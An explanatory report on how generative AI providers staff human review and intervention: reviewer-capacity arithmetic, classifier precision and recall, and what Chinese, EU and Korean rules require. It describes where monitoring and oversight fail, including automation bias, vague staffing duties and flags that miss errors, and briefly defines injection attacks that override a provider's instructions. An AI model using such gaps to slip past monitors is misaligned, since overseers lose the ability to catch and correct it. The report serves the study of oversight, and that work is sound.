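# Human review and intervention capability in generative AI services: what the rules require and what reviewers catch

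## What human review and intervention capability mean

A generative AI service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, produces text, images, audio or video for the public in response to requests. The provider is the organisation that offers the service and controls how it runs. Some laws and regulations require providers to have both human review and intervention capability. Human review means that reviewers, whom the provider employs or contracts, read outputs or conversations and judge them. Intervention capability is the authority, tools and staff to step in when something goes wrong, by stopping or changing an output, a conversation, an account, a feature or the whole service within a stated time. A provider can have one without the other. For example, its reviewers may read thousands of conversations a day without the power to stop any of them, or it may be able to shut down the service but have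 nobody checking for problems.

### A dangerous answer at three in the morning

Suppose a user cannot remember whether they took their evening dose of a heart medicine, and at three in the morning they ask a chatbot if it would be safe to take another. The chatbot says yes, but a second dose of this medicine could kill them.

The user sees the answer first but is badly placed to notice the mistake, because they asked about something they didn't know. A classifier, which is a model that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless, might catch it, since it can check an answer within moments of the chatbot writing it. If it finds a problem, it raises a flag, which is a signal that a conversation may need review. Flags can also come from keyword lists or user reports. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the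 tools that the company runs over users' content and behaviour. But these tools mainly check for signs that somebody is breaking the rules or planning harm, and a polite question about tablets followed by a confident wrong answer shows few such signs. A provider that builds its chatbot on another company's model may also hear about problems from that company. OpenAI asks developers to attach safety identifiers to their requests so that it can give them more useful feedback when it detects a policy violation, but that doesn't help much here because nobody has violated a policy. Quite possibly nothing flags the error, and it surfaces weeks later when a relative complains, or never.

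When a conversation is flagged, only software can respond within seconds. Without anyone on duty, a filter can withhold the answer, or the service can switch the conversation to a different model. OpenAI (2025) described a router that makes this switch in real time for sensitive passages, such as those showing acute distress.

Human review takes longer than automated checks. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or act on it. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, quoted the company's description of the small team that reviews threats against others as "authorized to take action, including banning accounts". OpenAI aims to revoke access "immediately" once it has determined that a user committed a bannable offence. It doesn't say how long a flagged conversation waits before a reviewer opens it, and overnight that wait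 may be most of the delay.

A ban would not help the heart patient, who broke no rule. A correction in the same conversation might help, or a human takeover, in which a person replaces the AI in the conversation. Other users who ask the same question need a different fix, perhaps a block on the topic or a rollback, which replaces a faulty model version with an earlier one. These actions require different permissions and probably different people. A reviewer who can close an account usually cannot replace the model, and the engineer who can may be unavailable.

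### Three positions for the reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. For a chatbot, real-time oversight covers two very different jobs, and a third begins after the answer is sent.

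In review before release, a person approves each output before the user sees it. This is "human in the loop" in the strict sense, although people often use the phrase for any arrangement that involves a human. The heart patient would not have received the answer if a reviewer had recognised the mistake. However, users have to wait for every answer to be reviewed, including the great majority that have nothing wrong in them.

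In live monitoring, often called "human on the loop", the service runs by itself while people watch signals and can step in. Users do not have to wait for a review. The first dangerous answer will usually get through unless an automatic filter stops it, but the monitors can still stop the rest of that conversation or keep the same answer from reaching many more users. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length, that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge from a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Monitors work at that higher level because they cannot read every conversation and rely on flag counts and alerts.

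In review after the fact, a person reads an output or conversation minutes or months after the user has received it. This adds no delay, but it comes too late for that user unless the harm is slow and the provider can still reach them. It mainly helps later users, because a reviewer who finds the heart-medicine error can get it fixed. The EDPS also warns that reviewing only a sample of a system's decisions can be unfair, because errors outside the sample can go unnoticed and the people affected have no immediate route to redress.

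Providers combine these positions. In the process OpenAI describes, software monitors conversations continuously and people read the ones it flags, so much of the human judgement comes afterwards. A provider that reports "human oversight" may mean any of these arrangements.

### Why nobody can approve every answer

Review before release prevents the most, but a large chatbot handles too many messages for people to review every answer. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send roughly 31 billion messages a week, or 4.4 billion a day, nearly all of which call for an answer.

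A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each answer and works eight hours without breaks can review 960 answers a day. Approving 4.4 billion answers a day would therefore take about 4.6 million reviewers at work every day, or 6.4 million on the payroll if each works five days in seven. Cutting the time to five seconds would still require a payroll of about 1.1 million, and five seconds is too short to read a long answer, let alone judge it. The EDPS similarly notes that confirming that an image shows a person driving is quick, while deciding whether it shows a driving offence takes longer. Most dangerous answers require the slower kind of decision.

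The rate of 26 messages per user is the least reliable number here, though if anything it has probably risen. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. An influx of occasional users could lower the average. This uncertainty hardly matters, because even if the estimate were ten times too high, the service would still need some 640,000 reviewers.

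Besides the staff it would need, reviewing each answer for thirty seconds would add at least five minutes of waiting to a ten-answer conversation, even without a queue. Strangers would also read every private conversation. Chatterji and colleagues avoided this even for research by having software classify about a million messages so that no person saw their content.

A realistic staff of a thousand reviewers working at this pace would read 960,000 answers a day, or about one in every 4,600. A person or an automated system therefore has to choose which answers the reviewers read.

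Review before release remains practical when there are few outputs and nobody needs them immediately. If a small publisher uses a model to draft forty short articles a day, one editor spending ten minutes on each can read them all in under seven hours, and holding a draft until the afternoon harms no one. The same goes for a clinic's patient leaflets or a company's press releases.

Even there, approval takes real work, because free text has no settled standard of correctness to check it against, as Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A text can connect true facts through faulty reasoning, or leave out relevant evidence, and so mislead even though no single sentence is false. Writing about policing and general-purpose AI, they conclude that such AI violates the assumptions behind human-in-the-loop oversight. That conclusion looks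 too strong for the publisher, since editors have always judged prose without such a standard. But it does count against any plan in which an editor only skims a draft before approving it.

### The five parts of intervention capability

Safety depends on being able to intervene when nobody approves something in advance. Intervention requires detection, authority, a working control, staff on duty and a record. Any one of these can be missing while the others look adequate in the documentation. Most of the cases the EDPS collects show this, though few involve chatbots.

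Human intervention can begin only after a problem is detected. The British company Babylon Health offered patients a symptom-checking chatbot alongside a National Health Service general-practice service. According to the EDPS, the healthcare regulator raised concerns in 2018 about cases in which the chatbot had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. If a system does not recognise a heart attack, nothing prompts it to call for a doctor. The EDPS concludes that designers cannot count on a system to hand over to a person in unusual situations, especially when they have built no mechanism for it to do so.

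Authority is a reviewer's right to act on what they have seen. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Formal authority can also be limited in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment advisers could override software that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In the three-in-the-morning case, the reviewer on shift has authority if they may switch off medical answers without first waking a director.

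The authority to stop a system is useless without a control that works under pressure. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had the authority to override it, but they had too little information and training, and they hesitated or struggled to do so in the emergencies that led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Staff will likewise hesitate to use a chatbot's kill switch if no one has tried it since launch, or if it can only shut down the entire service when the fault lies in one feature.

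Staff on duty means people who are awake, trained, able to read the language of the conversation and allowed enough time to think. The need for time is easy to overlook. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to override the system. Many processed the notices without proper review because management's internal targets put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of "fitting intentions", one of four conditions for effective oversight that it takes from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues.

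An activity log is a time-stamped record of what the service, its safety systems and its reviewers did. With one, the provider can establish which model version gave the heart-medicine answer, whether a classifier scored it, when a reviewer opened the case and how many other users received the same advice. The EDPS urges organisations to respond to a failure by examining alert thresholds, tools and procedures instead of blaming the operator. That is hard to do without a log, because investigators have to rely mostly on the operator's memory.

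### Terms for measuring review

An invented example helps distinguish a few terms for how well flags and reviewers work. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 108 conversations, of which 8 are harmful and 100 are harmless. Reviewers read all 108 and correctly judge 6 of the 8 harmful ones to be harmful.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
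| Base rate | Share of all conversations that are harmful | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | Share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags | 100 of 9,990, or about 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | 8 of 108, or about 7% |
| Reviewer catch rate | Share of harmful conversations shown to reviewers that they judge harmful | 6 of 8, or 75% |

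People confuse the false positive rate with precision more than any other pair of measures. This classifier has a false positive rate of only 1%, because it flags one in a hundred harmless conversations. Its precision is still below 10%, since more than nine in ten conversations in the reviewers' queue are harmless. This happens because the base rate of harmful conversations is so low that 1% of the harmless ones far outnumber the harmful ones it flags.

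Reviewers also know the classifier's result, so they are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This can lead them to confirm a flag they should have dismissed, or to clear a conversation just because the software scored it as low risk.

In a real service, nobody knows that there were 10 harmful conversations, because nobody has read the 9,892 that the classifier let pass. Recall is therefore always an estimate. A provider can measure the reviewer catch rate more easily with a seeded test, in which it secretly places known harmful cases in the review queue and counts how many the reviewers catch.

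## What Chinese rules require of generative AI providers

China's requirements come from several texts that differ in legal force. A 2023 regulation requires providers to act when they find illegal content or misuse. A national standard in effect since November 2025 calls for providers to have monitoring staff. A 2026 regulation makes staffing a legal duty for providers of companion chatbots, which simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. None of these rules sets a minimum number of staff or specifies working hours.

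### Acting on illegal content and misuse

The general regulation is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The measures have been in force since 15 August 2023 and cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface. They do not cover companies that only use a model internally. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a content producer, so it cannot treat a chatbot's answers like posts by its users.

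Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and to remove it. The provider must then correct the fault, for instance by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user exploiting the service for illegal activity, it must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end access, in line with the law and the user agreement. It must also keep records of the misuse and report it.

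If a chatbot writes a recruitment leaflet for a terrorist group, Chinese rules require the provider to block and delete the leaflet, change the model so that it won't write another, and tell the regulator. If the user repeatedly got the chatbot to write such leaflets, the provider must also act against the account.

Chinese law already required similar steps for material that users post. An appendix to the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC)'s 2025 guidelines on generative AI services for minors, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*, quotes the relevant article of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to stop transmitting illegal information immediately, remove it, keep records and report. Article 14 adds duties to stop generation and correct the model, which make sense only when the provider's own system wrote the material.

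The duties in Article 14 begin only once the provider has found a problem. The article doesn't require providers to search for problems, sets no staffing requirement, and gives no deadline beyond "promptly". Providers can find some problems through complaints, and Article 15 requires an accessible complaints channel with a published procedure and response time. But a provider that relied on complaints alone could arguably comply with Article 14 while missing most problems.

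It is also unclear how Article 14 applies to the wrong answer about heart medicine, because the duty to stop and remove covers illegal content. Most of the content that Article 4 bans is political, violent or obscene, but the article also bans false and harmful information, forbids harming people's physical or mental health, and calls for measures to make answers more accurate. A regulator could probably apply one of these provisions to a dangerous dosing error, but a reviewer who works from a list of banned subjects might still let it through.

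The measures contain no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

### Monitoring staff in the national standard

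The staffing requirement appears in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some of the companies the standard applies to, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

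Clause 6.5(b) requires a provider to have monitoring staff and to promptly improve the quality and safety of its output based on their monitoring. The number of staff must be "appropriate to the scale of the service", but the clause sets no ratio of staff to users or conversations, and no hours of duty. A note lists two of the staff's duties, keeping up with national policy and collecting and analysing third-party complaints. The list is open-ended, but neither of these duties requires staff to read conversations.

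The lack of a staff ratio looks deliberate, because the drafters set numbers elsewhere. At least 90% of sampled model output must be free of 31 listed risks, and a provider may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", a Chinese regulatory term for undesirable material. The drafters also required at least one auditor to approve every item of the labelled data that providers use for safety training.

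A fixed ratio would be hard to write anyway. A small service that produces 100,000 answers a day could cover nearly one in ten with ten reviewers who each read 960. At the same ratio, a service with 4.4 billion answers a day, the earlier estimate for ChatGPT, would need 440,000 reviewers on duty. "Scale" could also mean the number of users, flags or complaints, and the clause doesn't specify which. Flags and complaints seem the most sensible measure, since they determine how much work reaches the staff. However, a provider could then justify a smaller team by tuning its classifier to raise fewer flags.

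Software can do much of the monitoring that the standard requires. Clause 5.3 requires providers to monitor model inputs continuously to prevent attacks, including data theft and injection attacks, in which someone slips the model instructions that override the provider's own. It also requires regular monitoring and evaluation, and "model emergency management measures", which it doesn't describe further. Providers must deal promptly with the safety problems they find and adjust the model through targeted training. Clause 5.4 calls for a new in-house safety assessment after an important update, and clause 6.6 requires backups and recovery strategies for models, which a provider would need for a rollback.

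Clause 6.5(a) is more specific about users who keep misusing the service. The provider must detect illegal or unhealthy input with keywords, classifiers or other means. It must also set and announce a rule for suspending service, or taking a similar measure, when a user enters such material many times in a row or reaches a daily total that the provider chooses. The rule applies to what the user types, so a request counts even if the chatbot refuses it. A crude keyword counter might therefore cut off someone who keeps writing about suicide because they need help, and a provider would be wise to make an exception for such cases.

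The 90% threshold applies to the model's direct output, before any further processing. A model can pass even if one in ten sampled outputs contains a listed risk, so filters and staff may still have many risky outputs to catch. The provider can't avoid these outputs by having the model refuse every awkward question, because clause 5.2 requires it to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or clearly try to elicit illegal or unhealthy content.

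Clause 6.1 of the standard requires services for medical information or psychological counselling, where mistakes can do more harm, to have protection that matches the risk. The standard lists grossly inaccurate content among its 31 risks only for specialised services of this kind. The heart-medicine error would therefore count more clearly against a medical chatbot than against a general one, although endangering someone's health is a listed risk for both.

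### How a recommended standard gains force

The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) also classes the standard as recommended, and says it turns the goals of the Interim Measures into concrete criteria.

It is enforced through filing, a registration procedure that many services must complete before they open to the public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't define that category. Under CSAC's guidelines, a provider files with the local cyberspace office before launch, or completes a simpler registration if it calls a model that another company has already filed. It then displays the resulting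 number in the service, and files the algorithm separately within ten working days of launch.

The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 lists filing and registration among the tasks the standard supports, and an appendix gives methods for assessing compliance. A provider without monitoring staff may therefore have difficulty filing, even though the standard is formally optional. Filing is a poor time to assess staffing because it happens before launch, when the service has few or no users, and the right number of staff depends on how large the service becomes. Zhang and colleagues observe that Chinese AI regulation currently concentrates on oversight at entry points such as filing.

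### Stricter duties for companion chatbots

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July. They apply to AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives AI companions and virtual relationship services as examples. The firm thinks the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad, because nothing in the text extends them to those providers.

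Article 2 of the measures excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided that they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by another law firm, that condition applies to all the listed services. This matters for general-purpose chatbots, because a provider probably can't avoid the measures by calling its product a work assistant if it designed the product to comfort users regularly.

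Three articles cover staffing, monitoring and suspension:

- Article 9 requires technical measures and personnel for content management that suit the type and scale of the service and the characteristics of its users. It also requires management systems for emergencies, ethics review and data security, among other things.
- Article 10 requires providers to strengthen safety monitoring and risk assessment, correct systematic errors and handle safety incidents promptly, and keep network logs as the law requires. Safety measures must go live at the same time as the features they protect.
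- Article 24 applies when a provider discovers a major safety risk in its service. It must respond with steps such as restricting functions or stopping the service for users, and keep records.

Article 9 goes further than GB/T 45654-2025 because it is binding and requires providers to consider who their users are. Two companion services of equal size might need different teams if one mainly serves lonely pensioners and the other mainly serves students. Article 9 still sets no staffing ratio. Article 24 also covers cases that Article 14 of the 2023 measures may miss, since a major safety risk need not involve illegal content. For example, a companion service that makes thousands of users dependent on it could qualify. When an individual user is in danger, Article 13 requires the provider to intervene and to contact a guardian or emergency contact, but the final text dropped a draft requirement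 that a human take over.

These providers must also carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how well the provider identifies users in extreme situations and intervenes. Provincial offices review the reports in writing every year and can inspect a provider on site if they find it hasn't carried out the assessment properly. App stores must check a service's assessment and filing status, and must refuse, suspend, remove or attach a warning to apps that break the rules.

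The fines are small. Under Article 30, if an existing law sets a penalty, that penalty applies. Otherwise the authorities begin with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem, and they can require the provider to suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins convert to about US$1,500 to US$15,000. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to about US$30,000, when a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. For a large company, even the highest fine would cost far less than a review team, and removal from app stores or a forced shutdown would do much more damage than the fine.

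### Whether any text demands round-the-clock monitoring

Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 measures require providers to have people monitoring at all hours, and the monitoring clauses of GB/T 45654-2025 don't specify hours. Three other documents from 2025 could plausibly have included such a requirement: a guide on responding to generative AI incidents, CSAC's guidelines on minors, and new rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

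| Text | Legal weight | Staff | Closest thing to a time requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | No requirement | Prompt action after finding illegal content |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used in filing | Monitoring staff suited to scale | Continuous monitoring of inputs for attacks |
| Human-like interaction measures (2026) | Binding for companion services | Staff suited to type, scale and users | Prompt correction of errors |
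| Incident response guide (2025) | Guidance | Incident response team | Real-time automated monitoring |
| Guidelines on minors (2025) | Association standard | Reviewers suited to the service and its volume of content | Prompt blocking of harmful content |
| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | No requirement | Report within four hours |

TC260, the national committee that also prepared GB/T 45654-2025, issued the incident response guide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), the guide recommends an incident response team, training, drills and automatic alerts, with immediate reporting of incidents at level 3 and above. Zhang and colleagues add that it recommends automated real-time monitoring of inputs and outputs. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity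 Standard* (2025) outlines the guide's four stages, from preparation to review. None of these accounts mentions a 24-hour human watch. Summaries can omit details, so a provider that needs certainty should check the Chinese text. Even an explicit recommendation there would be guidance rather than law.

CSAC's guidelines on minors come closer to describing a review team. They call for safety reviewers suited to the service's features and the volume of content it produces, a special review strategy for areas aimed at minors, and training and appraisal to keep human review accurate and efficient. Their operative clauses contain no 24-hour duty either. Article 7 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which predate all of these texts and have been in force since March 2022, already required professional staff suited to the scale of the service.

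The rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, create the most practical pressure to have somebody available at night. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that an ordinary network operator must report incidents classed as "relatively major" or worse to the provincial CAC within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. If the four hours start at three in the morning, they end before most offices open, so a provider with nobody on call could miss the deadline without knowing that anything had happened.

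However, most harmful chatbot answers would not trigger this deadline. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, lists the thresholds. Harmful content counts as a relatively major incident when someone has attacked or tampered with a platform and the content then spreads widely, for example by staying on the home page for 30 minutes or drawing 10,000 views. A leak of personal information about a million people or direct losses of five million yuan would also qualify. A fatal answer given to one patient because of the chatbot's own error meets none of these thresholds.

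A provincial cyberspace office could still ask about staffing hours when a provider files. The national texts leave the meaning of "appropriate" staffing to whoever applies them, so a provider should confirm local expectations with the office that handles its filing.

### Doubts about enforcement

CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025 are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. That concern applies most obviously to costly requirements such as cleaning training data. The staffing clause has a different problem, because it is so vague that a provider can easily claim to meet it. A company can call its number of monitoring employees appropriate whether it has three or three hundred, and a regulator that disagrees has no published benchmark to cite.

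Penalties are also much heavier for security failures than for poor monitoring. JETRO reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible when a breach of security duties has grave consequences, such as a mass data leak. The top company fine is fifty times the highest fine in the companion measures. The security duties include planning for cybersecurity incidents and reporting them, but not employing enough people to read conversations.

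Under the incident reporting rules, according to Mayer Brown, an operator may receive a reduced penalty or none if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the harm and reported on time. It also has to submit a review of causes, response and lessons within 30 days of resolving the incident. A provider can show all this much more easily with trained staff and good records, so it has a reason to employ such staff even where no rule sets their number.

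## What European, Korean, British and American rules require

Outside China, few rules require a provider to have people read what its chatbot writes. The EU's detailed duty on human oversight covers only certain uses of AI and does not apply until December 2027. Korea's duty is similarly narrow. Britain's regulator expects large platforms to staff and train their moderation teams, though a private chatbot can fall outside its codes. California and New York require crisis protocols, but software alone can carry them out.

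### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants, the employer is the deployer and the company that built the chatbot is the provider.

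Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. A recruiter might need to know that the interview chatbot is less reliable for applicants with a stammer.
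- They must remain aware of automation bias, for instance when the recruiter reads applications that the chatbot has already ranked.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 might mean that an applicant did better than 62% of the others, or that they gave 62% of the expected answers.
- They must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all. The recruiter can invite an applicant whom the chatbot ranked last.
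- They must be able to intervene or halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. For the interview chatbot, a safe state might mean that applicants in mid-interview keep their answers and can finish with a person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the provider, which doesn't employ the person using the system, such as a recruiter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 26 covers the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles require a person to oversee the system.

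Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how quickly people must step in, and it sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Live monitoring could satisfy that for some uses, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output.

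### Which chatbots Article 14 covers, and from when

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its purpose. Annex III lists one group of high-risk uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The other group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A chatbot that answers questions about recipes and homework belongs to neither group, however many people use it. If the same model powered both that chatbot and the interview tool, only the interview tool would need Article 14 oversight.

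Most people who ask about their tablets in the middle of the night will be using a general chatbot. If it gives the wrong answer about heart medicine, Article 14 doesn't apply, because the provider never intended the chatbot for medical use. A chatbot sold for diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device and so become high-risk, and Annex III separately lists systems that triage emergency patients.

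None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

Even after those dates, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. An interview chatbot launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 as long as its design stayed much the same. Few companies are likely to benefit for long, because they often replace the models behind their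 chatbots, but what counts as a significant change could well be disputed.

### Whether anyone can enforce awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can easily enforce the duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer deferred to the machine, since the reviewer may have been tired or may have looked carefully and made an honest mistake. Psychologists usually establish a bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions. Doing this for one company's oversight process after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive.

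It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a hiring system's provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But a human overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the overseer accepts the system's list, nobody can say for certain whether that was automation bias or sound judgement.

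The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles and how long their shifts are. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will assume a warning is enough to meet the duty.

They respond to this problem by pointing to the word "effectively" in Article 14. Because oversight has to be effective, they argue, a provider can't issue a warning and never check whether it made any difference. As practical proof, they suggest having experts examine people's working conditions, including the information those people received about bias and the time stamps on their decisions.

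That reply is persuasive when review is badly run. If the records show that someone confirmed 300 flags in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, an expert hardly needs an experiment to conclude that the arrangement invited automation bias. The reply is weaker when a reviewer took a reasonable time and still agreed with a wrong output. A regulator could probably show that a process was prone to bias much more often than it could show that bias caused a particular decision. Showing that the process was prone to bias may be enough for a duty meant to prevent harm.

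A chatbot company that employs its own reviewers could less easily blame somebody else, since it controls both the software and the workload. But unless its service is high-risk, Article 14 doesn't oblige it to do anything about automation bias. The Omnibus weakened Article 4, the Act's more general rule on staff knowledge. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

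### EU duties that already apply to chatbots

The AI Act places some duties on the companies behind ordinary chatbots. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had extra obligations since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

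These duties belong to the model's developer, so a small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model doesn't normally have them. They don't require anyone to read conversations. But the definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to, so a fatal answer about heart medicine could qualify. Under the voluntary code of practice for these models, a developer sends its first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death. China's duty to remove illegal content also applies only once the company knows of the problem.

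Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, but an ordinary image generator also breaks it if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The recitals mention filters, abuse detection and a procedure for acting on reports, but not human reviewers. Even so, the ban comes closer than anything else in the Act to requiring intervention capability from an ordinary generative AI service, because a provider that can't act on the reports it receives would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

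The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for enforcing these rules on AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which includes the big laboratories' own chatbots. The Office can demand access to a system, inspect offices, question staff and order a company to preserve its records. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For now, though, the Act has few human review requirements that the Office can enforce against an ordinary chatbot.

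The Digital Services Act requires human involvement only in handling complaints. Under Article 20, an online platform must let users challenge decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform can't make them by automated means alone. The platform may still fully automate the original decision. The article requires timely handling of complaints but sets no deadline.

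This law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public at their request. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition, so if a chatbot provider closes a user's account by mistake, the user probably can't rely on Article 20. A service with a public gallery of generated images, or one where users publish chatbot characters for others to talk to, is more likely to be covered. Small and micro enterprises are generally exempt.

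### Korea's duty for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI. This category, which resembles the EU's high-risk list, covers AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and loan decisions. Article 34 requires companies that supply such AI, or products and services using it, to arrange the supervision, manage risks, explain the AI's results as far as technically possible, protect users and keep records of what they did. The article doesn't specify how many supervisors are needed or how quickly they must act.

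Article 34 does not cover a general chatbot unless it serves one of the listed purposes. The provider must tell users they are dealing with generative AI and label the output, but neither duty requires human reviewers. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must separately have a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. The Act does not specify how much of that work people must do.

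The sanctions are light. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about US$20,000. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

### Britain's codes on moderation staff

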